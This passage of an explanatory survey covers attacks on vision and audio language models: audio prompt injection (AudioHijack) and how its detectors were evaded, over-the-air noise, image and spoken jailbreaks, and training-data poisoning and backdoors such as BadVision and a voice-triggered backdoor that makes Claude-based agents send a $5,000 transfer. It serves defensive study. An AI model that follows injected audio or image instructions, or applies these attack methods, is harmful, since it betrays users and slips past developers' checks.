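Chen and colleagues first tried warning the model by adding a description of the attack to the prompt, with examples of a normal and a hijacked answer. On Voxtral-Mini, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for refusals and phishing links.

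Asking the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. The check almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse or claim to hear nothing, since these look like ordinary failures. It did better on openly malicious answers, so its detection rate for the dangerous attacks is higher than the overall 28%.

Other detectors tested whether the altered sound was fragile. One hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much the predicted words changed. Its equal error rate was between 21% and 36%, too high for a product that handles many recordings. Another, WaveGuard, compared the model's predictions before and after distorting the sound in various ways. It did little better than guessing, possibly because the echo survived the distortion.

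The most successful detector was a simple classifier that recognised AudioHijack by its effect on attention, since the attack makes the model attend unusually strongly to the recording and less to the request. It caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Chen and colleagues then made an adaptive version that steered attention less strongly. The detector caught only 69% of these attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

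This adaptive attack was mild, because it only weakened one part of the original method. An attacker who included the detector's score in the search might do better, so 69% isn't a lower limit. The detector also needs access to the model's internal attention values, which a company that rents a closed model normally doesn't have.

The detector could also raise many false alarms. If the first test contained equal numbers of normal and altered recordings, the detector flagged about 2% of the normal ones. At that rate, a service where one recording in 1,000 is an attack would get about 20 false alarms for every attack the detector caught.

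### Noise played through the air

AudioHijack needs the user to give the model an altered file. An attacker might instead play a sound in a café or an office that other people's assistants pick up. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues tested this in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025, presented at EACL 2026), using the weights of Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024.

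Sadasivan and colleagues computed short noises that made the model write phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The noises worked every time when the model received them directly as audio files. The researchers then played noise from a laptop, recorded it with an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise computed without regard for the loudspeaker and the room never worked in this test. When they computed the noise using random changes that imitated the effects of playback and recording, the success rate reached 100%. Each of these success rates comes from only ten answers, so they show that the attack is possible but are weak evidence of how reliable it would be in other rooms.

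Sadasivan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the phrase. The model had no calendar or bank account to act on, and no user was making a competing request. The researchers point out that a real assistant may have a separate wake-word detector and ask for a password before sending money. The noise also doesn't resemble normal speech or music. Their test shows that a computed sound can still work when played through the air, and AudioHijack shows that one can override a user's request and trigger a tool, but neither study combined the two.

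Sadasivan and colleagues also made noise that interferes with a user's own speech. Adding it digitally to recordings gave the model's transcripts an average word error rate of 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of the same maximum loudness. Playing the noise through the air alongside speech also made transcripts worse. Telling the model to ignore background noise barely helped, and the noise that triggered "Hey Qwen" still worked every time.

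The attack using the recorded version of that noise failed completely when the researchers changed the recording's sample rate or compressed it with EnCodec, a neural network that encodes sound in a compact form. Noise reduction stopped the attack only at full strength. At 75% strength or less, the attack still succeeded every time.

As with images, an attacker who expects this processing could account for it when searching for an effective alteration. Sadasivan and colleagues think such adaptive attacks would work but didn't test any, so their results are weak evidence that compression would protect a real product.

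### When the model can also see

A model that receives both video and sound could in principle notice when the two disagree. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only the sound could still make such a model answer wrongly. An attack succeeded if the model answered a question about a clip correctly before the change and gave any wrong answer after it. One perturbation had to work for all the clips in a test.

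Researchers tried six ways of disrupting VideoLLaMA2, an open model from 2024, and a combination of all six. The table shows the results for some of them on multiple-choice questions about videos. The last column gives the strength of the original sound relative to the perturbation, in decibels. At 0 the two are equally strong, and below 0 the perturbation is stronger.

| What the perturbation targeted | Success rate | Original sound relative to perturbation |
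|---|---|---|
| The audio encoder's vectors | 89.1% | −1.8 dB |
| Attention to the sound | 56.2% | 0.3 dB |
| Attention to the video | 18.7% | −1.0 dB |
| The probability of the correct answer | 10.3% | −11.5 dB |
| All six targets together | 96.0% | −6.2 dB |

The combined attack lowered the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9% without changing the video or the question. The model stayed nearly as confident in its answers, so a product couldn't rely on low confidence to detect the attack.

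But the perturbation behind the 96% was about four times as powerful as the original sound. Hussain and colleagues say that attacks can succeed with little distortion, and they give limits for two measures of it. Among the attacks that meet both limits, the highest success rate is 56.2%, and that attack's perturbation is still almost as strong as the original sound, so a person would probably hear it. Loudness alone doesn't explain the results, since the loudest perturbation was also one of the least effective.

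Perturbations computed on one type of clip worked much less often on another. The combined perturbation, which Hussain and colleagues had computed on clips from the main test, succeeded 13.8% of the time on questions about musical performances. When they computed a perturbation on musical clips, it succeeded 89.1% of the time on those clips and 2.3% of the time on the original test.

The evidence that these attacks work on newer models is weaker. Hussain and colleagues attacked two 2025 models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, by lowering the probability of the correct answer. With full access to the weights, this method succeeded 5.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.4% on Qwen3-Omni, compared with 10.3% on VideoLLaMA2. Attacking the encoder also changed Qwen3-Omni's vectors much less than VideoLLaMA2's. The 96% result comes from one older model, and perturbations made on one model rarely worked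 on another.

The January version of the paper tested only digital changes to the audio and didn't test any defences. Hussain and colleagues added a fourth model and simulated room echoes for the version presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, and report that the perturbations remained effective. A simulation can't fully replace a test with a real loudspeaker and microphone, but it makes it somewhat more credible that the attack would work on audio played aloud.

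Researchers can't compute perturbations like these directly for closed models, so they need other ways to compare those models. In *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of four general types of audio attack and tested six models on it, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored the answers using conventional measures, GPT-4o as a judge, and human ratings. GPT-4o was the most resilient, but the ranking doesn't show how well its successor, GPT-Live, would do.

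## Why do refusals learned from text fail on images and speech?

A vision-language model that refuses a forbidden request in text may answer when part of the request is given as an image. The attacker then needs only a type of input that the model refuses less often, and can do without gradients or a computed perturbation.

This difference can be measured with MM-SafetyBench, a 2024 test collection that gives each request both as text alone and as text with a picture. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 972 samples from it and sent the unsafe requests to six models in both forms.

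| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, picture and text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The two LLaVA models are now outdated, but the two commercial models are much newer, and their refusal rates were still 22 to 26 percentage points lower when there was a picture. When a model doesn't refuse, its answer isn't always harmful. On the four open models, an average of 61% of the unrefused answers did what the request asked, 31% did so partly, and 7% were off the subject.

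### Too little practice outside text

One common explanation is that models learn to refuse mainly from text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) points out that unsafe examples with images or sound are much harder to collect than written ones. If this shortage causes the failures, adding unsafe image and audio examples to the training data should help.

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model that takes images, sound and video. Training the model on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with pictures, cut the attack success rate for images from 82.1% to 34.1%. The rate for sound also fell, from 56.6% to 37.4%, but the rate for video rose from 65.6% to 72.8%. A second training set, SPA-VL, lowered the rate for images only to 63.2% and raised the rate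 for video to 88.6%. So extra safety training helps, but training with pictures doesn't reliably protect the other kinds of input.

### The same meaning in an unfamiliar place

A model may recognise a forbidden request in writing but answer its equivalent in pictures because the encoder and adapter map the pictures to internal representations that don't trigger its refusals. This second explanation addresses what goes wrong inside the model, which a shortage of examples doesn't explain.

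To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the model's internal vectors for written requests it had refused and for harmless written requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, d, that leads from answering towards refusing. The position of any input x along it is

s(x) = (e(x) − μ) · d

where e(x) is the input's vector and μ is the average for harmless inputs. The model tends to refuse when s(x) passes a certain threshold.

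For each of the four open models, the researchers then shifted the vectors of 50 harmless requests with pictures along d. The models refused between 68% and 92% of them. Shifts of the same size led to refusals in at most 8% of cases when made in the opposite direction, and at most 18% when made at right angles to d. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when a picture is present, but unsafe requests with pictures often fail to trigger it. On Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of the unsafe written requests lay beyond the threshold, compared with 42.6% of those with pictures. On LLaVA, the shares were 31.9% and zero.

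Making a model refuse harmless requests shows that this direction controls refusal. It is weaker evidence that a shift along it is the reason unsafe requests get through, and the thresholds are rough, since Zhang and colleagues estimated each one from 20 harmless inputs. Guo and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. They measured the average displacement g between written requests and versions with the same meaning in other forms. From this they removed any part that lay along their own refusal direction, r:

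g′ = g − (g · r / |r|²) r

Subtracting a multiple of g′ from the model's vectors undoes some of the displacement without directly pushing the input towards refusal at that layer. Attack success still generally fell. The later layers moved harmful requests towards refusal on their own, and moved harmless ones much less. Too large a correction damaged the model's general abilities, so Guo and colleagues built a version called ReGap that adjusts the correction to each input. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ReGap reduced average attack success from 65.7% to 20.8%, compared with 36.1% after training on VLGuard.

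This is good evidence that these models already had much of the ability they needed. It doesn't rule out the first explanation, because more safety training with pictures and sound might have kept the displacement from mattering. The displacement doesn't always favour the attacker. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, images and sound can also shift a harmless input towards refusal, whatever it contains.

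### A request in two harmless halves

The third explanation is that an attacker can split a request between text and picture so that neither part looks forbidden. For example, the text might ask how to make the object in the picture, and the picture might show a weapon. A model that checks the two separately would detect nothing forbidden in either.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models had missed the combined meaning. When given both forms of each unsafe request, two commercial models rated the intent as the same in 97% and 98% of cases. When the models didn't refuse, most of their answers also addressed the forbidden subject at least in part, so they had evidently combined the two halves well enough to answer. This is evidence, at least on this collection, that the models didn't simply fail to understand the requests. But asking a model to compare two requests directs it to their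 intent, and a model that understands a request well enough to answer it may still not recognize it as forbidden.

A comparison with another test gives the explanation some indirect support. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, kept the request whole and added pictures that only supplied context. This raised attack success by 8 to 13 points. The pictures in MM-SafetyBench, which can carry part of the request, were associated with a drop in refusals of 22 points or more. The two studies used different models, requests and measures, so the larger effect may have other causes. A better test would give the same models the same requests, both whole and split between text and picture, with equally relevant pictures.

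### Pictures that make a request look legitimate

MMJailBench contains 272 forbidden requests. Wang and colleagues combined each with six kinds of wording, five kinds of picture, and two ways of giving the instruction (as ordinary text or as text drawn in an image). That makes 16,320 tests for each of 16 models. GPT-5 rated how harmful each answer was on a scale of 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

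The attack success rate ranged from 2.2% on GPT-5 to 78.4% on GLM-4.6V. It was 9.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30.5% on Gemini 3 Flash and 42.6% on Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5 graded its own answers, so its first place is less certain. Rates also varied by subject. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful help with 42% of the requests about deception and 12% of those about violence.

In a separate comparison of pictures, the success rate without any image was already 34.8%.

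| Picture | Attack success rate | Change from no image |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.7% | +13.0 points |
| Identity credential | 45.2% | +10.5 points |
| Scene related to the task | 44.9% | +10.1 points |
| Professional role | 43.6% | +8.8 points |
| Dangerous object or setting | 43.2% | +8.5 points |
| Blank image | 37.0% | +2.2 points |
| Random noise | 35.5% | +0.8 points |
| Nature photograph | 35.5% | +0.7 points |

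Earlier work had found that a blank image could make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. On these models a blank image made little difference, so the content of the picture matters much more than its presence. Documents and credentials had the largest effect, perhaps because the models treat them as evidence that the user has permission. In Gemma 3, an open model, authorisation documents shifted the internal vectors in a consistent direction across all subjects, and the model's attention to the harmful words in the request fell. Wang and colleagues observed this pattern but didn't test the effect of changing it, so it may accompany the weaker refusals without causing them.

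Wording affected attack success much more than any picture did. The most and least successful kinds of wording differed by over 40 points, and stories, structured tasks and academic framing were among the most successful. Much of the weakness to images that benchmarks report is therefore a weakness to wording, which attackers can exploit with text alone.

The same tests check whether FigStep, an early attack that draws the forbidden request as text inside an image, still works. FigStep relies on safety training on typed language failing to recognise the same words in a picture. On average, the 16 models gave harmful answers to 50.7% of typed requests and 40.6% of drawn ones. Excluding drawn requests that failed because the model misread or misunderstood them raised the second figure only to 42.3%. Drawing the words therefore no longer reliably works better than typing them, though the effect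 depends heavily on the model. The rates for the two forms differed by about 34 points on Gemini 3 Flash and by less than one on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Images computed to produce forbidden answers

An attacker with a model's weights can also search for pixel changes that make harmful answers more likely, using the same method that makes the model output a chosen sentence. *Seeing No Evil*, a paper on attention by Li and colleagues, credits Qi and colleagues with pioneering these jailbreaks.

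Li and colleagues found that the model's tendency to attend to its safety instructions often hinders the ordinary search, conflicting sharply with about a fifth of its updates. Their attack, which draws the model's attention away from those instructions, removed much of this conflict and needed 40% fewer updates. With a budget of 8/255, it succeeded 59.0% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the ordinary search.

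The three explanations matter less when an attacker computes a new image to defeat a particular model's refusals. Even a model that treated pictures and text exactly alike could be vulnerable to this attack. But such images have transferred poorly to other models, so the evidence on commercial models comes mostly from attacks that use wording and ordinary pictures.

### Forbidden requests spoken aloud

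In the broadest comparison for speech, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), Feng, Liang and colleagues converted 100 forbidden requests into synthetic speech and gave the audio files directly to ten open audio-language models. A language model judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators.

Feng and colleagues found that the models usually refused forbidden requests that were simply spoken aloud. These requests succeeded 7.1% of the time on average, ranging from never on Qwen3-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat to 22% on Audio Flamingo 3. The researchers didn't send the models the same requests in writing, so these figures don't show how much less often the models refused speech than text.

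Reading out a conventional text jailbreak raised the average success rate to 17.6%, and burying the request among harmless tasks raised it to 16.5%. Narrative framing, which puts the request into a role-play, was the most successful change of wording, at 37.6%. A model's record on plain requests is evidently a poor predictor of how it will handle role-play. Narrative framing raised the rate from zero to 45% on Qwen3-Omni and from 19% to 86% on Voxtral Small, but lowered it from 22% to 5% on Audio Flamingo 3.

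Making a model treat speech more like text can extend its written refusals to speech, but it can also carry over the text model's weaknesses. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) argues that if a model represents speech and text in nearly the same way, a jailbreak that works in writing should also work when someone reads it aloud. Jailbreaks may also carry over for other reasons.

### Why twenty attempts look more dangerous than one

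The highest success rate in the comparison by Feng and colleagues was 45.8%, for an attack that tried up to 20 vocal variants of each request and counted as successful if any of them worked. The variants differed in accent, emotion, age, gender, speed and language. The other rates given so far came from a single attempt per request.

If each attempt has probability p of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

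1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A model that refuses 19 times out of 20 can therefore appear to fail most of the time, even though each attempt is no more likely to work than before.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If they had been, and each had worked as often as a plain request did, at least one of 20 would have succeeded 77% of the time. The measured rate was much lower, probably because the models answer some requests when they are spoken in many different voices and refuse others in nearly every voice. In the extreme case, if 5% of requests always work and the rest never do, 20 attempts at a request still have only a 5% chance of success.

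Changing the voice reached 45.8% with 20 attempts, while telling a story reached 37.6% with one and would probably do better with 20. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that changing the voice is more effective. It is the more relevant figure for a user who can keep trying, but it is a poor guide to what a third party could achieve with one chance to play a recording. Preparing and testing the vocal variants also took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 for a story.

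The researchers translated the requests into nine other languages, and only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. Some of the successes may therefore come from weaker refusals in those languages, which would also affect written requests, rather than from the use of speech.

A second test avoided this problem by keeping the English words and the original synthetic voice. Feng and colleagues changed only the sound, for example by adding noise or echo or altering the pitch. The best of 20 versions succeeded 22.3% of the time, so changing the sound alone can weaken refusals. Most of the increase came from a few models. The success rate on Audio Flamingo 3 rose from 22% to 62%, while on Qwen3-Omni it rose from zero to 1%.

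### What the two defences cost

Feng and colleagues tested two defences. The first was VoiceShield, a guard model that checks each recording and blocks those it classifies as malicious. The second was a written prompt instructing the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer the rest normally. They also measured how many of 100 harmless requests the models refused.

| Test | No defence | Guard model | Defensive prompt |
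|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 vocal variants | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 sound changes | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average attack success | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

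The guard model stopped nearly all the jailbreaks that people would recognise as jailbreaks, but had little effect on the vocal variants. The defensive prompt worked against every kind of attack on average, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. It seems to have made the models more likely to refuse in general, as well as better at recognising harmful speech.

The defensive prompt's side effects varied by model. With the prompt, Voxtral Small refused 51% of harmless requests, up from 1%, and harmful requests hidden among harmless tasks succeeded 50% of the time, up from 39%. MiDashengLM, another open model, refused only 14% of harmless requests with the prompt, up from 5%, and its average attack success rate fell from 32.0% to 10.7%.

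Some models look safe partly because they refuse many requests, including harmless ones. MOSS-Audio-4B had the lowest average attack success rate without a defence, 5.3%, but it refused 56% of harmless requests.

Some of the harmless requests in this test touch on sensitive subjects, such as a story whose main character takes drugs. The models would probably refuse fewer questions about train times, so 46.1% is not an estimate for everyday use. But attacks are much rarer in practice than in a test where half the requests are harmful. If these rates held and one request in 1,000 were an attack, then for every 100,000 requests the defensive prompt would stop about 18 more attacks and refuse about 29,000 more harmless requests.

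### Does everyone get the same answer?

A model may refuse one person's request but answer the same request from another because of how they speak. Feng and colleagues review several studies that found such differences. In one, jailbreaks in synthetic non-native accents succeeded more often than those in native accents. In another, moderately expressed emotion made models more likely to comply. A third found that changing the speaker's apparent age or gender could weaken refusals.

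These studies measure which speakers obtain forbidden content more easily. Ordinary users are more likely to notice the opposite error, when an assistant refuses a harmless request because of an accent or an anxious tone. Feng and colleagues' comparison includes refusal rates for harmless requests, but all those recordings used the same kind of voice, a middle-aged man speaking English in a neutral accent and tone, so the rates can't show whether this happens.

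Feng and colleagues' tests of vocal variants don't settle the question either, because each variant changed several features at once. The researchers caution that a feature's share of the successful recordings doesn't show how much it contributed. A fair test would need to give a model the same harmless and forbidden requests in voices that differ in only one respect, using both recordings of real people and synthetic speech.

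## Can an attack be planted during training?

An attacker who can interfere with a model's training may not need to alter the user's picture or recording. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. A backdoor has no effect until a trigger the attacker chose appears.

Suppose a taxi firm wants to mislead travellers who photograph the station's free shuttle bus. Poisoning the model could make it describe any photograph of the shuttle as a paid taxi, while a backdoor would make it do so only when the firm's logo is in the picture. A developer who tests the model on photographs of the shuttle will notice the poisoning but miss the backdoor. The two attacks overlap in practice because attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning data.

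### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can tamper with the captioned pictures used to train an encoder, or with the example requests and answers used to train the complete model. CLIP was trained on more than 400 million captioned pictures. Anyone can put captioned pictures on the web, but one person's pictures will be a tiny part of such a collection. Sets of example requests are much smaller, so a few bad examples have more effect, though developers also tend to choose these examples more carefully. An attacker can also publish an encoder, an adapter or a whole model that already contains a backdoor, for others to download.

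Liu and Zhang (2025) compared these routes in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. Some earlier attacks altered the type of adapter used in BLIP-2, which many newer models don't have. Others used poisoned example requests, but the backdoors depended on the weights of the whole model and didn't carry over even between two sizes of LLaVA. Liu and Zhang also tried two existing ways of poisoning captioned pictures, but these moved CLIP's vectors only slightly towards the picture they had chosen, raising the similarity by about 0.03. They had to train the encoder themselves to control its output in detail.

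### Training pairs that look correct

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) showed how to poison training data without leaving anything a human checker could find. The models it used are now outdated.

In one test, they wanted a model to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. Photographs of Trump captioned "Joe Biden" would look wrong to anyone who checked the data. Xu and colleagues instead took photographs of Biden, with accurate captions that named him, and altered them slightly. With F as the encoder, b as a photograph of Biden and t as a photograph of Trump, they looked for the perturbation δ, within a budget of 8/255, that minimised the distance

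‖F(b + δ) − F(t)‖

A person who checks the altered image sees Biden and a correct caption. But the language model receives vectors like those for a photograph of Trump, paired with text about Biden, and learns to connect the two. When a user later sends an unaltered photograph of Trump, the encoder produces similar vectors and the model identifies him as Biden.

Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean pairs with poisoned pairs mixed in. With 30 poisoned pairs, the attack worked on more than 60% of new photographs. With 50, or 1.4% of the data, it worked on more than 95% of photographs of Trump. In a second test, the model misidentified a car's engine warning light as the low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. The model's scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

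The poisoned model could also give misleading advice, such as presenting junk food as healthy. Another version of the attack made the model describe playing video games as good for physical health, but the clean model already did this for about half of the test pictures.

The attacker didn't need the target's own encoder, because pictures altered using two other models generally still worked on LLaVA-1.5, though less well. The attack also still worked after JPEG compression in three of four tasks. Xu and colleagues tested no defences.

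### A logo that changes one word

In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) assumed a more powerful attacker, a dishonest developer or service provider who trains and then distributes the model. Their usual trigger was a small logo in the corner of the picture. In one version of the attack, the logo made LLaVA-1.5 replace a single word in its answer, such as "dog" with "cat", and leave the rest mostly unchanged. In a simulated driving task, the same method made the model describe a red traffic light as green. The other version added text chosen by the attacker to the answer, such as a malicious link.

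The training had to teach the model both to misbehave when the logo was present and to answer normally when it wasn't. When Yuan and colleagues left out the second part, the model also misbehaved on 90% to 100% of the pictures without a logo.

With both parts, the word swap worked on 97.4% of captions on average and the added text on 99.6%. When the user asked a question about the picture, the rates fell to 65.2% for the word swap and 28.2% for the added text. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low rate for added text to the short answers. Without the logo, the model misbehaved at most 2% of the time on average.

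This backdoor relied heavily on training the encoder. When Yuan and colleagues trained only the other parts of the model, the attack's success rate on captions fell from 98% to 26% for the word swap and from 100% to 48% for the added text.

### Why one encoder can affect many models

Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, changes only the encoder. Developers often download a public encoder and keep it fixed while they train the rest of the model, because further training could degrade it. Training the rest of the model therefore does not remove a backdoor in the encoder, and every model built on that encoder contains it.

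BadVision's trigger is a perturbation, limited to 8/255, that works on any picture. Liu and Zhang first computed a perturbation that moved pictures' vectors towards that of a target picture, such as a cat lying on a rug. They then trained the encoder to move the vectors of perturbed pictures the rest of the way, while still giving normal vectors for unaltered pictures. The encoder needed only small changes because the perturbation had already moved the vectors part of the way.

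When pictures contained the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 described the target instead of the real picture 100% of the time on five collections of photographs, and MiniGPT-4 did so 98% to 99% of the time. A universal perturbation with the same budget but no backdoor succeeded between 10% and 53% of the time on LLaVA and at most 3% on MiniGPT-4. On pictures without the trigger, LLaVA's scores fell by only 1.4 points on average. The backdoored encoder also worked every time in a larger version of LLaVA with no further training, though this was a fairly easy test because the two versions are closely related.

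The language model in these experiments is intact. It describes the cat in its own words and can answer further questions about it, so searching its answers for a fixed suspicious phrase would find nothing.

Speech models can inherit backdoors in a similar way, depending on the attacker's goal. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues used the click of a typewriter as a trigger. When they trained a whole system on poisoned data, the click made it label a speaker as angry 93.7% of the time. Repeated clicks made it write a fixed sentence instead of the transcript 99.2% of the time. They then kept the poisoned encoder and retrained the other parts on clean data. The false "angry" label still appeared 63.5% of the time, but the fixed sentence never did.

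A likely reason is that every clean system learns what angry speech is like, so the encoder only has to make the recording resemble it. The retrained parts had never learned to connect the click with the attacker's sentence. The same explanation fits BadVision, whose target is a picture that a clean language model can describe.

### Emotion, accent and speed as triggers

A trigger can be a property of the recording itself, such as an accent or a faster pace, rather than a separate sound. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three audio-language models to refuse forbidden spoken requests unless the recording had such a property. A user who knows the trigger can then reliably jailbreak the model.

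They poisoned at most 100 recordings, which is 5% of the training examples from AudioSafe, their collection of 2,000 items. The table shows the average attack success rate, first without a defence and then with two defences. One removes everything except speech from the recording, and the other mixes the model's weights with those of a clean copy.

| Trigger | No defence | Speech only | Mixed weights |
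|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

Keeping only the speech in a recording defeats the noise trigger but does little about triggers in the speech itself. The average result for mixing the weights overstates how well that defence worked. After mixing, Qwen2.5-Omni gave irrelevant answers and refused at most 22% of the forbidden requests that had no trigger. On MiniCPM-o, the speed and noise triggers still worked more than 90% of the time.

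In their survey of audio jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues cite this work and a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues as evidence that emotion and accent are effective triggers even at low poisoning rates. Lin and colleagues' figures support this much better for emotion than for accent. Emotion worked more than 90% of the time with 3% of the examples poisoned, while accent stayed near 40% on two of the three models with 5% poisoned. On two other collections of requests, the accent trigger succeeded 52% to 53% of the time, but the same models also failed to refuse about 45% of the requests without the accent, so the training had mostly weakened refusals in general there.

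Lin and colleagues' formula represents emotion as a quiet signal added to the recording, so the experiment doesn't establish that a speaker who was actually upset would set off the backdoor.

Poisoning more data to strengthen a weak trigger can reduce a model's accuracy on clean inputs, which would make the attack easier to notice. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) attacks systems that recognise emotions, but does not use emotion as the trigger. The attack's success rate rose with the share of poisoned data, but accuracy on clean recordings fell.

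### When one person's voice is the trigger

In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues built a backdoor triggered by a particular person's natural voice. The attacker has to train the model but does not need access to the victim's recordings.

Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. They trained speech models first to tell speakers apart, and then to produce the attacker's output for Dench and ordinary transcripts for other people. The training used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. On real recordings from other sessions, Whisper-medium transcribed 90.2% of Dench's clips and 1.7% of other people's as "I am hacked". When the targets were four other actors, the attack's success rate was only 50% to 68%.

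A more dangerous version of the attack added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript. Whisper-medium added the request for 93.2% of Dench's clips. Krčo and colleagues passed altered transcripts to agents in a simulated bank. When the request was present, an agent based on Claude Haiku made the transfer 47.9% of the time, and one based on Claude Opus did so 82.3% of the time. Together, these rates imply that the Opus agent would make the transfer for about 77% of Dench's clips. The request reached the agents as part of the user's own words, with little to mark it as suspicious. A person could still see it in the transcript, and an agent that asked for confirmation before sending money would give the user a chance to stop the transfer.

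The training also made the models worse at their normal tasks. On one general test, Whisper-medium's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Two Qwen models produced the attacker's phrase for 19% and 26% of the clips in that test, none of which came from the target. A developer who compared such a model with the original on varied recordings would probably notice the difference.

### What would an attack cost?

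These attacks take little computing. Xu and colleagues needed 86 seconds on one graphics card to make each poisoned picture, or about 72 minutes for 50. Liu and Zhang trained their encoder in eight hours, using 5,000 ordinary photographs.

Getting poisoned pictures into a large training set could be much harder. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned data, a set of a million pairs would need about 14,000 poisoned ones. One graphics card could make them in two weeks, but the attacker would also have to get them all past the developer's data selection. If the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, far fewer would be enough. Xu and colleagues tested only one size of clean data set, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

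BadToken, BadVision and the attack on Dench avoid this problem but require control of training. Krčo and colleagues suggest that a malicious employee or a compromised supplier could have that control. An outsider could publish an altered copy of a popular model, but would have to persuade developers to use it instead of the official one.

### Finding and removing backdoors

Further training on clean data removes some backdoors. Krčo and colleagues found that it removed theirs. In the BadToken experiments, it quickly weakened the version that added text, but the word swap still worked 90% of the time after five passes through 1,000 clean examples. The model had also begun to swap the word in 15% of pictures without the logo. These studies used different models and training, so developers can't tell from them how much clean training is enough.

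Cleaning the input has similar limits. Yuan and colleagues tried a method that disrupts possible triggers in a picture and then restores it with an image generator. This lowered the word swap's success rate from 98% to 22% when the trigger was a logo, but only from 99% to 66% when it was a patch. With the patch, the added text still appeared every time. Disguising the speaker's voice made Krčo and colleagues' backdoor less likely to activate, but an adaptive attack got around this defence.

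A developer can also examine an encoder before using it. The detector DECREE searches for the smallest perturbation that makes an encoder give many different pictures similar vectors. Backdoored encoders tend to need a much smaller perturbation than clean ones, so DECREE treats a score below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor. It detected an older attack, BadEncoder, but gave the two BadVision encoders scores of 0.220 and 0.498, close to those of clean encoders. Liu and Zhang had trained the BadVision encoders to ignore the kind of perturbation DECREE looks for.

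In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adapters in backdoored models react unusually strongly to small perturbations. They reset the most sensitive parts of the adapter to their values from before the poisoned training, and report that attack success fell almost to zero with no loss of normal performance. The method requires a trustworthy copy of the original adapter and may not help when the backdoor is in the encoder.

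*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) checks each picture as it arrives. It reports that triggers draw the model's attention away from the text, and it removes the image vectors that attract too much of it. Checking attention also detected AudioHijack until Chen and colleagues adapted their attack, so an attacker might be able to train a backdoor that disturbs attention less.

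Filters for training data often depend on poisoned examples having recognisably different vectors from clean ones. Fortier and colleagues found no direct separation between poisoned and clean recordings in a speech model trained on several tasks at once, where the vectors grouped mainly by task. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) presents a programmable backdoor for vision-language models. It doesn't propose a specific defence, but suggests that developers will probably have to combine data filtering with checks on the model's internal vectors and monitoring during use.

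## Which defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

Developers usually test a new defence on existing attacks, which measures how well it stops attackers who don't know about it. Once the defence is in use, attackers can study it and change their images or recordings to get past it. With a mild change of this kind, AudioHijack evaded the best detector against it more often.

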